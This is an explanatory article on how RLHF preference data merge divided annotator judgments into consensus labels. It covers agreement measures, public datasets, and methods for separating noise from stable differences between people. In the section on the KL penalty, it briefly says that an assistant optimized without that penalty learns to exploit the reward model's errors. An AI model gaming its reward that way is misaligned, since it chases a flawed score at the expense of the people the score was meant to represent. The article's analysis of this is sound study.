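# Annotator disagreement with consensus labels in preference data and what it means for learning human values

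## How individual judgments become one label

Preference data record which of two responses from an AI model people judge to be better. Developers of AI assistants use these data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the responses people favour instead of towards a fixed list of correct answers. An annotator, someone the developer pays or recruits to judge responses, reads a prompt with two candidate responses (a preference pair) and picks one. When several annotators judge the same pair, the developer usually merges their choices into a single consensus label, most often by majority vote, and trains only on that label.

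Annotators often disagree with the consensus label. A deviation is an annotator's label that differs from the consensus label on the same item, and the deviation rate is the share of all annotator-item pairs that are deviations. A deviation may come from inattention, an unclear question, or a lasting difference in what people like or believe to be right. Developers often describe RLHF as a way to align AI systems with human values, so it matters whether merging labels removes mistakes or people's views.

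### One pair, from annotator to assistant

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) reproduces a pair of responses from MultiPref, a public preference dataset. The prompt asks for recipes for five blue cocktails. Response A begins with a Blue Hawaiian and its ingredients, while Response B opens with a cheerful sentence about blue drinks before giving its recipes. One annotator preferred A and another preferred B. If a third also preferred A, the consensus label would be A, and the choice of B would be a deviation from it.

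The training set then gains one row with the prompt, the preferred response and the other response. A two-to-one vote produces the same row as a three-to-none vote.

From many such rows the developer trains a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced so that it outputs a single number, the score of a response. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give it in this form:

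P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two responses, and A ≻ B means that the annotator prefers A. The function r(x, A) is the score of response A to prompt x. The logistic function σ converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that the annotator prefers A. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A's score is higher by 1, and about 88% when it is higher by 2. Because the predictions depend only on differences between scores, adding 10 to every score changes none of them, so comparisons can't measure how good a response is in absolute terms.

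Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each row is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response labeled the winner and y_l is the other response. For the cocktail pair, the penalty is about 0.69 if the model scores both responses equally, 0.13 if it scores A higher by 2, and 2.13 if it scores B higher by 2.

In the last stage the assistant writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the assistant towards higher scores. The quantity it maximises is

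E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the responses y that the assistant writes. The policy π is the assistant's probability of giving each possible response, and π_ref is the same probability for the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much π differs from π_ref, and the positive number τ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model has errors, and an assistant trained to maximize the score without a penalty learns to exploit them. If bare recipes win often enough across the dataset, the assistant drops the cheerful openings for everybody, including the people who liked them.

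### Ways of merging

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe simple majority voting, which treats the most common label as the truth and discards the others. They also describe harmonisation, in which annotators discuss a disputed item or an extra annotator breaks the tie.

If annotators rate responses on a scale, the developer can average the ratings. Dissenting ratings shift the average, but the average alone doesn't show whether annotators were divided or mostly agreed on a middling rating. For example, ratings of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1 have a mean of 2.8, and so do ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2.

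Filtering removes dissent before any averaging. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an open dataset for training reward models, the research team hired about 1,000 annotators through the vendor Scale AI, collected up to five annotations per sample, and kept the three most in agreement. Under that rule, ratings of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1 become a unanimous 4. The quality checks also removed annotations from people who consistently had low agreement with others, and across all stages the team and its vendor excluded about half of what they had collected. Some of that was surely careless work. But a rule that selects on agreement cannot distinguish a careless annotator from a careful one with unusual preferences, and any agreement measured afterwards is partly a result of the selection. Xu and colleagues note that the dataset at first contained only mean scores and that a later update added the individual annotations.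 A blunter filter drops the whole item when annotators disagree, on the assumption that the item is too hard.

The cheapest way to label a comparison is to ask one person. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, all from the same contractor. They write that most comparisons had a single labeler because of cost. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two responses at each turn, so the person having the conversation also supplied the label. Their interface recorded how strong each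 preference was, but they left out the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, regardless of strength.

When each item has only one annotator, disagreement cannot appear in the data because there is no second label to compare. Annotators still disagree, though. When Ouyang and colleagues compared labelers, the labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

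Kraus and Kroll argue that majority voting, harmonising labels and dropping disputed items all rest on the assumption that labels uncover one hidden quantity, which disagreement has obscured. For preference pairs, that quantity would be a single ordering of responses that all annotators share and each perceives with random error. The Bradley-Terry formula can treat differences between annotators only as random error, because the reward r depends on the prompt and the response and has no term for the annotator.

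A probability of 73% from this formula can also mean that 73% of people in a population prefer A, with nobody making an error. Bai and colleagues come close to this interpretation when they check their scores against how often crowdworkers chose each response, and conclude that a high score predicts how often people will prefer the assistant, provided those people resemble the crowdworkers. Both interpretations use the same equation, but they give a fitted score different meanings when the labels are divided.

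The assumption of one shared preference came from the budget and the mathematics, and the developers did not necessarily believe it. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that no one can train a system aligned to everyone's preferences at once, and that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target, for instance when a text disproportionately affects a minority group.

### Where the single truth came from

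The idea is much older than RLHF and was reasonable in its original setting. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on patient records, where observers make errors and nobody has the true answer to check them against. Their method estimates each observer's error rate anyway. It starts from a guess at the true labels, works out how often each observer departs from them, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in their survey *Beyond Consensus*, write models of this family as p(y_ij | z_i, a_j), the probability that annotator j gives item i the label y_ij, given the item's one true label z_i and the annotator's own error pattern a_j.

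Weighting observers by their accuracy can beat a majority vote. Suppose one observer is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If the first observer says yes and the other two say no, the weight for yes is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 and the weight for no is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability of yes is therefore about 89%, even though the majority said no.

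A patient either has had a certain illness or has not, so a true z_i exists even if nobody knows it. For the cocktail recipes, z_i is much less obvious. The model estimates one anyway, and therefore assigns a high error rate to an annotator who reliably likes a friendly opening when most of the pool does not.

In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty disputed seven "myths" of human annotation, among them that each example has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, and that one annotator per example is enough. They wrote that often more than 90% of examples are seen by only one annotator. Their evidence came from asking people which medical relation a sentence expresses. Annotators all agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expresses treatment. They disagreed about a sentence in which antibiotics were in short supply and DDT was used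 to control the insects that carry typhus. The same kind of people did the same task in both cases, so their disagreement is information about the second sentence, which is vague.

Aroyo and Welty's experiments show that some sentences can reasonably be read in several ways, but they do not support the pair's broader claim that truth is entirely relative outside mathematics. In practice, the two were also less permissive than that claim suggests, because they still looked for bad workers. They identified them as people who persistently disagreed with the crowd and also failed to agree with any other worker. The second condition protects a like-minded minority, which a filter on overall agreement would not. It does not protect a careful person whose view nobody else in the pool shares.

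Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, whether from ambiguity, uncertainty, genuine disagreement or several right answers, and reserves "error" for things like attention slips. She thinks assuming a single truth makes sense where people highly agree, as on whether an image contains a bird, but often fails for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. She also cites evidence that training only on high-agreement items can make a model perform worse, which is a reason not to filter out the other items even if accuracy is the only goal. She lists how to separate errors from real variation as an open problem.

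Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data annotation published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. They argue that researchers working in the "ground truth" paradigm still treat human disagreement as technical noise. Xu and colleagues make the same complaint about preference data, noting that the major public datasets have either one annotator per comparison or one merged label.

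### Three readings of a deviation

The annotator who chose response B may have done so because of noise, meaning variation that would not recur if she judged the same pair again. She may have been tired or clicked the wrong button. If noise is the only cause of disagreement, merging the judgments is right, and it works better with more annotators. For example, if everyone shares one preference and each person reports it correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time and a majority of nine about 90%.

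Her choice could instead result from an unclear question. The instruction may have used "better" without specifying in what respect, or the prompt may have left open whether the user wanted a quick list or something to read. Bai and colleagues deliberately let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Someone who takes helpful to mean quick to use and someone who takes it to mean pleasant to read can choose differently without disagreeing about either quality. More votes would not fix this, but a clearer question might. However, rules that make people agree can also produce poor categories. Kraus and Kroll retell the case of a team that classified violence on television with rules strict enough to produce high agreement, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

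Or she may like friendly openings, and would choose the same way tomorrow and on the next prompt about soup. This is a stable difference, meaning one that recurs on repeated or related items, whatever its cause. If 30% of people stably prefer B, a larger panel only makes it more certain that B loses, and the label describes those 30% no better than before.

These explanations for disagreement can overlap. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "thorough" will deviate from the consensus in the same direction every time, even though the cause is the wording of the instructions. Having her judge the same pair again would rule out noise, but it would not show whether she has different preferences from the other annotators or understands the task differently.

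Stable differences also vary in how much they matter. A liking for recipes without a preamble is a matter of taste, and an assistant that ignores it causes mild irritation. Other stable differences are value differences, which come from what people hold to be good, right or harmful. A prompt might ask for a joke mocking a religious figure, with one response that tells the joke and one that declines. An annotator who thinks mocking the sacred is wrong will pick the refusal, and one who thinks no belief should be exempt from ridicule will pick the joke. As in the cocktail case, the label only marks one response as preferred. The reason is usually not recorded, so a refusal picked on principle looks the same as one picked because the joke was not funny.

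## How often annotators depart from the consensus

The simplest measure of disagreement is percentage agreement, or how often two annotators give the same item the same label. Early RLHF papers reported it, and later work still quotes their figures. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 76% for summarization and 73% for general instructions.

The original papers report a wider range of agreement rates. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers comparing summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data. On a subset that the researchers also judged, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found 73% agreement among the labelers who produced their training data and 77% among a second group, which had not taken the screening test.

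Annotators disagree much more often on difficult comparisons. The summarization researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Discussion raised agreement to about 95% on the comparisons they discussed, but it is unclear from that figure whether they corrected mistakes or just persuaded each other.

### Agreement measures

Two annotators who choose at random between two responses agree half the time. If they can also declare a tie, and choose at random among the three labels, they agree a third of the time. Partial credit for ties raises the score expected by chance. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of language models trained on open instruction data, two annotators earned a full point for giving the same label and half a point if exactly one of them called a tie. They scored 0.72, while random choice among the three labels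 would score 0.56. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly list agreement figures from 60% to 77% in earlier preference studies, including 63% for Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and warn that such percentages are not directly comparable.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement two annotators would reach if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If both annotators use A and B equally often, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. For ordered labels, such as ratings, a weighted kappa penalizes large gaps more than small ones. The quadratic version squares the gap, so it penalizes ratings of 1 and 5 sixteen times as much as ratings of 1 and 2.

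Kappa can be low even when agreement is high if one label dominates. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four judges, which were language models rather than people, agreed 84.3% of the time on whether a legal answer was faithful to its sources. Yet kappa was lower than for the other qualities they judged, because 86% of the answers carried the label "fully supported". Two judges who gave that label at random 86% of the time, and a single other label otherwise, would agree on 76% of answers, so 84.3% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.35.

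Krippendorff's alpha compares amounts of disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two labels, and an alpha value alone doesn't show which measure was used. Broukhim and colleagues had people rate two text responses from 1 to 100 and also pick one of them or a tie. Alpha was 0.23 for the ratings but 0.03 for the raw choices, even though the same people judged the same responses. They attribute the near-zero value to their design, which varied the order of the responses, so two people who preferred the same response could have their choices recorded under opposite letters.

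The deviation rate is easier to interpret because it is the share of individual labels that differ from the consensus. But a rate of 20% could come from every annotator dissenting occasionally or from a few dissenting most of the time. The rate also doesn't measure how strongly the dissenters felt.

All of these measures average over items, so they don't show whether a dataset contains many pairs in which neither response is better. Suppose annotators agree on every pair in one half of a dataset and choose at random on the other half, where neither response is better. Any two of them will agree 75% of the time. They will also agree about 75% of the time if every pair has a better response and each annotator independently picks it with probability 0.85.

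### MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Two public datasets include individual labels, so disagreement over preference pairs can be measured directly. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs built from 5,323 prompts, and four people judged each pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, two were ordinary crowdworkers and two were experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Each person either declared a tie or chose a response and marked it as significantly or slightly better.

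In *HelpSteer2*, annotators gave each response its own helpfulness score. Three people scored each sample at first, and the team added two more annotators if the scores differed by more than 2 points. Samples had 3.41 annotators on average, so most had three.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed both datasets, including the HelpSteer2 samples that the original team had dropped for high disagreement. They converted HelpSteer2 scores into preferences by treating a difference of 1 between two responses' scores as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every judgment was a tie or a slight preference. A stricter count included only pairs for which some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred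 the other.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Diverging pairs | about 39% | 24% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | about 11% | 15% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

The paper prints the 11% as "0.11%", which must be a slip, since 74 of its 500 MultiPref test pairs meet the stricter rule.

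These figures show that disagreement is common even after Zhang and colleagues set aside the mildest cases, but the figures are not deviation rates. One dissenter is enough to make a pair diverge, and if every diverging pair in MultiPref had a three-to-one split, those pairs would add only about 10 percentage points to the deviation rate. The share of diverging pairs also tends to rise with the number of annotators, because each additional annotator might dissent. That could explain part of the gap between the two datasets. Which dataset has the larger share also changes under the stricter rule, so these figures don't establish that either one is more divided.

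The disagreement rate for the same data also depends on how disagreement is counted. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares the labels of MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts, finds that the two experts on a pair disagree 50.1% of the time. This is higher than 39% even though it involves two people instead of four, apparently because a tie against any preference, however slight, counts as disagreement. For about half of the dataset, the "majority" label of the two experts therefore depends on a tie-breaking convention.

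Filtering can change the numbers just as much. In HelpSteer2, weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after clearer guidelines and quality checks. It reached 0.791 in the released data, after the team removed the roughly 10% of samples on which helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. This last figure isn't directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 0.389, which concerns preferences between two responses rather than ratings of single responses.

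### What chance alone produces

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can predict individual annotators' judgments. Three professional annotators judged each of 700 conversations for harmlessness, and three judged each of another 700 for helpfulness, choosing A, B or neutral. The study reports a deviation rate from the consensus of 20.2% for harmlessness and 23.3% for helpfulness.

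He and colleagues take the majority of three labels as the consensus and exclude items on which the three annotators gave three different labels. Each remaining item with any disagreement therefore has exactly one deviating label out of three. They describe the deviation rates as shares of items in the main text but define them as shares of annotator-item pairs in the appendix. Under the appendix definition, the 20.2% deviation rate for harmlessness means that about 61% of the items with a majority had a dissenter. For helpfulness the share is about 70%.

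Random error could produce that much dissent. Take the simpler case of two labels, and suppose three annotators each pick the better response with probability p, independently of one another. They split two to one with probability 3p(1 − p). In a split, one label in three deviates, so the expected deviation rate is

3p(1 − p) × 1/3 = p(1 − p)

Under pure noise, the deviation rate in panels of three cannot exceed 25%, its value when everyone flips a coin (p = 0.5). A rate of 20.2% fits pure noise with p near 0.72, and 23.3% fits p near 0.63. The same formula applies to the early agreement figures. If two annotators agree 73% of the time when choosing between two labels, the deviation rate in panels of three is half of the remaining 27%, or 13.5%, which corresponds to p near 0.84.

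He and colleagues used three labels, which raises the level for random guessing. If all three labels are equally likely, the annotators are unanimous with probability 1/9, split two to one with probability 6/9, and give three different labels with probability 2/9. Once the last group is out, the deviation rate is

(6/9 × 1/3) / (7/9) = 2/7, or 28.6%

The annotators did not use the labels equally often. On harmlessness, they chose neutral 43.9% of the time. Random guessing in the proportions they used would give rates of about 27.9% for harmlessness and 28.5% for helpfulness. The observed rates are below these, more clearly for harmlessness.

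*SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence in language models, makes a similar comparison with three annotators and four labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of samples, compared with 6.25% expected from random guessing, and exactly two agreed on another 52.54%. Among samples with a majority label, this works out to annotators departing from that label 19.1% of the time, compared with 30% for random guessing.

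Beating random guessing, however, shows only that the annotators responded to something in the items, which few people would doubt. The more serious noise hypothesis is that they share a preference and report it with errors. Suppose each annotator gives the shared label with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other two labels at random. This model reproduces the 20.2% departure rate for harmlessness with q near 0.71 and the 23.3% rate for helpfulness with q near 0.63, without assuming any lasting difference between annotators.

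These rates alone also cannot show whether annotators deviate by mistake or because their preferences differ in lasting ways. As with a Bradley-Terry probability, 72% of labels favoring one response can mean that everyone prefers it and reports this correctly 72% of the time, or that 72% of people prefer it and nobody makes a mistake. Random panels of three produce the same splits equally often in both cases, so the deviation rate is 20.2% in both. Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha are also the same.

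Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as the same person's judgment on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favored the same response in only 68% of them. The sample is small, but the result makes it hard to assume that a deviation from the consensus reflects a settled view.

### The annotator's own vote and the size of the panel

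The rates from He and colleagues include an annotator's own vote in the consensus. In a panel of three, an annotator can therefore deviate only when the other two agree with each other, because if either sides with her, she is in the majority. This is why coin flippers deviate only 25% of the time in the two-label case. When each annotator is compared with the other two, on items where those two agree, coin flippers deviate 50% of the time.

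The published rates allow the same correction. Among harmlessness items with a majority, 20.2% of labels deviated from it and 39.4% belonged to unanimous items. In both cases, the other two annotators agreed with each other. The remaining labels were on the majority side of a split, where the other two annotators disagreed and so provide no consensus for comparison. Leaving out the annotator's own vote therefore gives a deviation rate of 20.2 / (20.2 + 39.4), or about 34%. The helpfulness rate rises from 23.3% to about 44%. These higher rates describe more fairly how often a person differs from other people, but they are no better evidence of meaningful dissent, since labels chosen at random from three equally likely options would give 67%.

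Counting an annotator's own vote in the consensus also shrinks the differences between annotators' deviation rates. Suppose the other two members of a panel each pick the better of two responses 72% of the time. With her own vote included, an annotator who picks at random deviates on about 30% of items, and one as accurate as the others deviates on about 20%. With it left out, the rates are 50% and 34%. When He and colleagues tested whether annotators who often deviate are harder to predict, they left out each annotator's own vote for this comparison. They report that including it gave weaker estimates in the same direction.

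The effect of a single vote shrinks as the panel grows, so panel size changes the deviation rate even when the annotators stay the same. The table shows the expected rates for two labels when each annotator independently picks the better response 72% of the time. The last column excludes items on which the remaining annotators tie.

| Annotators per item | Own vote included | Own vote left out |
|---|---|---|
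| 3 | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| 5 | 24.2% | 32.0% |
| 9 | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Very many | 28.0% | 28.0% |

With many annotators, the consensus is almost always the better response, so each person departs from it about as often as they make an error. In smaller panels, an annotator's own vote can make their error the consensus, and the error then doesn't count as a deviation. Excluding that vote from the consensus raises the deviation rate above the 28% error rate, because the few remaining annotators are sometimes wrong together, and a correct label then counts as a deviation. Panels with an even number of annotators can also tie. Under the same assumptions, four annotators would split two to two on about 24% of pairs, and somebody would have to break those ties or discard the pairs.

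A larger panel can therefore have both a higher deviation rate and a better consensus label. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common label from three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Broukhim and colleagues estimated the reliability of text ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, at 0.24 for one rater and 0.74 for the average of about nine. The average is more reliable because individual differences partly cancel out, though any two raters still disagree as much as before.

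## How to tell noise from stable differences between people

A 70/30 split in favor of response A can come from a uniform pool of annotators, who each choose A 70% of the time, or from a divided pool, in which 70% always choose A and 30% always choose B. One judgment per annotator can't distinguish the two pools, but asking the same annotators to judge the pair again can. Annotators in the divided pool always repeat their first answer, while those in the uniform pool repeat it with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%.

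| Annotator pool | Labels for A | Two people agree | One person repeats her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: everyone chooses A 70% of the time | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Mixed: half choose A 90% of the time, half 50% | 70% | 58% | 66% |
| Divided: 70% always choose A, 30% always B | 70% | 58% | 100% |

The same reasoning works for any pool. If annotator i chooses A with probability p_i, and these probabilities average p̄, two different people disagree with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄), while annotator i contradicts herself with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i). The gap between the two is

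2p̄(1 − p̄) − average of 2p_i(1 − p_i) = 2 Var(p_i)

Var(p_i), the variance of the probabilities across annotators, is zero if annotators are interchangeable. The gap is 0.42 − 0.42 = 0 in the uniform pool and 0.42 − 0 = 0.42 in the divided one. Anonymous single judgments contain no information about the p_i beyond p̄, so the variance can't be recovered from them.

### Splitting a rating into parts

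Psychologists and survey researchers deal with this by splitting each measurement into components, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply the idea to annotation. In a simple version, the rating that annotator i gives response j on occasion t is

y_ijt = m + b_j + a_i + d_ij + e_ijt

Here m is the overall mean, and the item effect b_j is how far above or below m people in general rate response j. The annotator effect a_i is how generously annotator i rates in general. The annotator-by-item effect d_ij is her lasting like or dislike of response j, beyond what the other terms predict, and e_ijt is error that changes from one occasion to the next.

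If the overall mean is 3, people rate this response half a point above it, and the annotator is half a point more generous than average, the model predicts a 4. Suppose she gives a 5. The extra point could mean that she likes this response more than others do (d_ij) or that she was in a good mood (e_ijt). Her single rating contains only the sum of the two. Adding annotators or items doesn't separate them, because a dataset in which d has variance 0.6 and e has variance 0.4 looks the same as one with the values swapped. Having each person rate the same response twice separates them, because d_ij stays the same while e_ijt changes. The average squared difference between a person's two ratings is twice the variance of e, and subtracting the variance of e from the variance the model leaves unexplained gives the variance of d.

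Preference pairs make the problem worse. When an annotator compares A with B, her generosity raises both ratings equally and cancels out, leaving

(b_A − b_B) + (d_iA − d_iB) + (e_iA − e_iB)

Any difference in taste or values between annotators therefore ends up in the d terms, the terms that cannot be separated from noise without repeated judgments.

A small study of machine translation shows how asking raters the same question twice helps separate noise from stable differences. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), 14 students compared 400 pairs of English translations from German and saw 100 of the pairs twice. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.24 between raters but averaged 0.51 between a rater's own first and second answers. Under the additive model, 0.24 is roughly the share of variance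 that comes from the items, and 0.51 is roughly that share plus the annotator-by-item part. About a quarter of the variation would then be shared judgment, another quarter stable individual judgment, and half noise. This estimate is crude because the two alphas don't have exactly the same baseline and self-agreement varied a lot between raters. People also have less reason to disagree about translations than about religion or politics.

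Kreutzer and colleagues then dropped the raters who contradicted themselves most. The five who remained had an average self-agreement of 0.73, but their agreement with one another was only 0.39, so carelessness did not explain all the disagreement. Five people are too few to settle much, but filtering by self-agreement is a good idea because, unlike filtering by agreement with the panel, it keeps raters who consistently disagree with the others.

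Chew and colleagues fitted their model to VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, in a blinded second round, the same four judged whether each label and its explanation held up. Chew and colleagues broke down the variance in these verdicts:

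| Source of variation in the verdicts | Variance |
|---|---|
| Who was judging | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pairing of labeler and judge | 0.23 |
| Who had written the label | 0.02 |

They treat the pairing term as a sign of lasting differences in interpretation, and conclude that VariErr fits individual truths better than a single shared one. The evidence for this is thin. Their logistic model also implies a residual variance of about 3.29, and when that is included, the pairing term's 0.23 is only about 4% of the total variance. The 16 pairings include each judge with her own earlier labels, so part of the term may just reflect people approving their own work. The second round also asked judges for approval rather than a new choice, and a person can accept the reasoning behind a label she would not have picked.

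Chew and colleagues also counted an annotator as wrong if she later rejected her own label. By this measure, nearly all the variation was between annotators and almost none between items. But the measure captures how often people go back on their own answers, so it shows differences in consistency or strictness and is weak evidence that their views differ. Chew and colleagues caution that two annotators may keep agreeing because they share a shortcut or had the same training, and that sparse data without repeats can leave the components confounded.

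### Correcting for self-inconsistency

With some repeated judgments, a developer can estimate how many people truly differ. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define a person's primary label as the one she would give most often if she judged the same item many times, attentively and with no memory of her earlier answers. The flip rate p is the chance that any given label is not her primary label. With two possible labels, her two answers differ when exactly one of them is a flip, so the rate r at which people contradict themselves is

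r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Take a hypothetical dataset in which people repeat their own answer 82% of the time and two different people disagree 37% of the time. Then r = 0.18 and p = 0.10. Two people with the same primary label still disagree 18% of the time, because one of them flips. Two people with different primary labels disagree 82% of the time, because now a single flip makes them agree. If d is the share of pairs of people whose primary labels differ,

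0.37 = 0.18(1 − d) + 0.82d = 0.18 + 0.64d

and d is about 30%. Simply subtracting 18 from 37 would give 19%, which is too low because it ignores the people who differ but agree by accident. About two thirds of the observed disagreements in this example are between people who truly differ. The rest are between people who would usually give the same answer.

An estimate for the whole dataset doesn't need many repeats. With 500 independent repeats, the sampling error in r leaves d between about 27% and 32%, and with 50, between about 20% and 35%. Judging one particular annotator is harder because all 50 repeats would have to come from her.

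The calculation also assumes that every item has the same flip rate. With the same averages of 18% self-contradiction and 37% disagreement between people, half of the items (the easy ones) could produce no self-contradiction and the other half (the hard ones) 36%. Then d would be 19% if people truly differ only on the easy items, but 37% if half of all pairs of people truly differ on the hard items. Developers should therefore estimate r separately for groups of similar items, and Gordon and colleagues group items by how much annotators disagree about them.

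The time between sessions also affects r. If annotators remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, noise looks smaller than it is. If they really change their minds, the change counts as noise. Some annotators also have no primary label for some pairs. An annotator who finds two responses equally good but has to pick one will contradict herself half the time, and the formula gives her a flip rate of 50% even though she has no preference.

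### The disagreement deconvolution

Gordon and colleagues go further and correct the labels item by item. They start from several labels per item and a flip rate, and estimate the share of annotators who hold each primary label. With two possible labels, this is

(observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

and they set negative results to zero. If four of ten annotators call a comment harassment and p is 0.10, the estimate is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 37.5%. If only one of ten does, the estimate is zero, and the method treats the lone dissenter as a flip. For K labels, p/(K − 1) replaces p in the numerator and K/(K − 1) replaces the 2 in the denominator, on the assumption that flips spread evenly over the other labels.

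They then draw at least ten labels per item from the estimated shares and score a classifier against all of them, so that it gets credit in proportion to the share of people who would agree with it. On a comment-toxicity task from Jigsaw, a Google unit, classifiers had reached a ROC AUC of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. After the correction, even an ideal classifier that always predicts the majority label reached only 0.73. The correction changed little on classic tasks such as object recognition, as one would hope if it measures real disagreement.

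The method works much less well with the small panels common in preference data. Suppose everyone shares the same primary label on every item, p is 0.10, and each item has three annotators. No primary labels dissent, but 10% of the raw labels do. The correction leaves unanimous items at zero but gives the minority in a two-to-one split a share of 29%. Averaged over all items, the estimated share of primary labels that dissent is about 9%, hardly better than the raw 10%. The errors would cancel if the method didn't set the negative estimates for unanimous items to zero. Correcting the average disagreement rate instead, as in the hypothetical dataset above, gives the right answer of zero here.

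For datasets without repeats, Gordon and colleagues offer a substitute. They use singular value decomposition, a technique from recommender systems, to predict each annotator's labels from those of people who label similarly, and take the share of wrong predictions as the flip rate. On the Jigsaw data, actual repeats gave an average flip rate of 0.122. The substitute gave 0.163 when they tested predictions on the data used to fit them and 0.222 on held-out data. They recommend testing on the fitting data because the result is closer to the rate from repeats. If the flip rate were the same on every item, two people with identical views would disagree 21% of the time at a rate of 0.122 and 35% of the time at 0.222. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute works badly for people whose views are stable but unlike anyone else's. It can't predict their labels, so it treats their stable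 differences as noise.

### Shuffling the names

A permutation test, which also works without repeats, checks whether it matters who gave which label. It requires annotator identities, several annotators per item, and many items per annotator. The analyst chooses a statistic that measures how much annotators differ and computes it on the real data. She then shuffles the names among the labels within each item and recomputes the statistic, thousands of times. Shuffling keeps each item's labels but breaks their link to the annotators who gave them. If the real value is well above the shuffled ones, some annotators' habits persist across items. Because she shuffles only within items, an annotator who happened to receive harder items doesn't cause a false alarm.

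Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, ran this test on VariErr and on R2, a dataset in which four annotators rated how closely two questions paraphrase each other. They measured 20 features of the written explanations, such as length, hedging and quotation, and computed the share of each feature's variance that lies between annotators. This share averaged 3.9% on VariErr, against 0.6% with the annotators' names shuffled, and 12.9% on R2, against 0.7%. On each dataset, at most one of 5,000 shuffles produced a share as high as the real names did.

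The annotators' habits are therefore real, but on VariErr they are much harder to detect in a single answer than in an average of many. A classifier guessing which of the four annotators wrote a single answer was right 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It was right 96.4% of the time when given the average of 50 answers by the same person.

These results are about how people write, and someone can have a recognizable prose style without having unusual preferences. For preference data, the analyst would shuffle the choices themselves. If she then compares deviation rates, a careless annotator will produce a positive result, because carelessness is a persistent habit too. How often each person picks the longer response is more informative. If most people pick it 65% of the time, random clicking can pull an annotator's rate towards 50%, but not down to 30%. Anyone at 30% over many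 pairs is choosing shorter responses systematically, perhaps on purpose.

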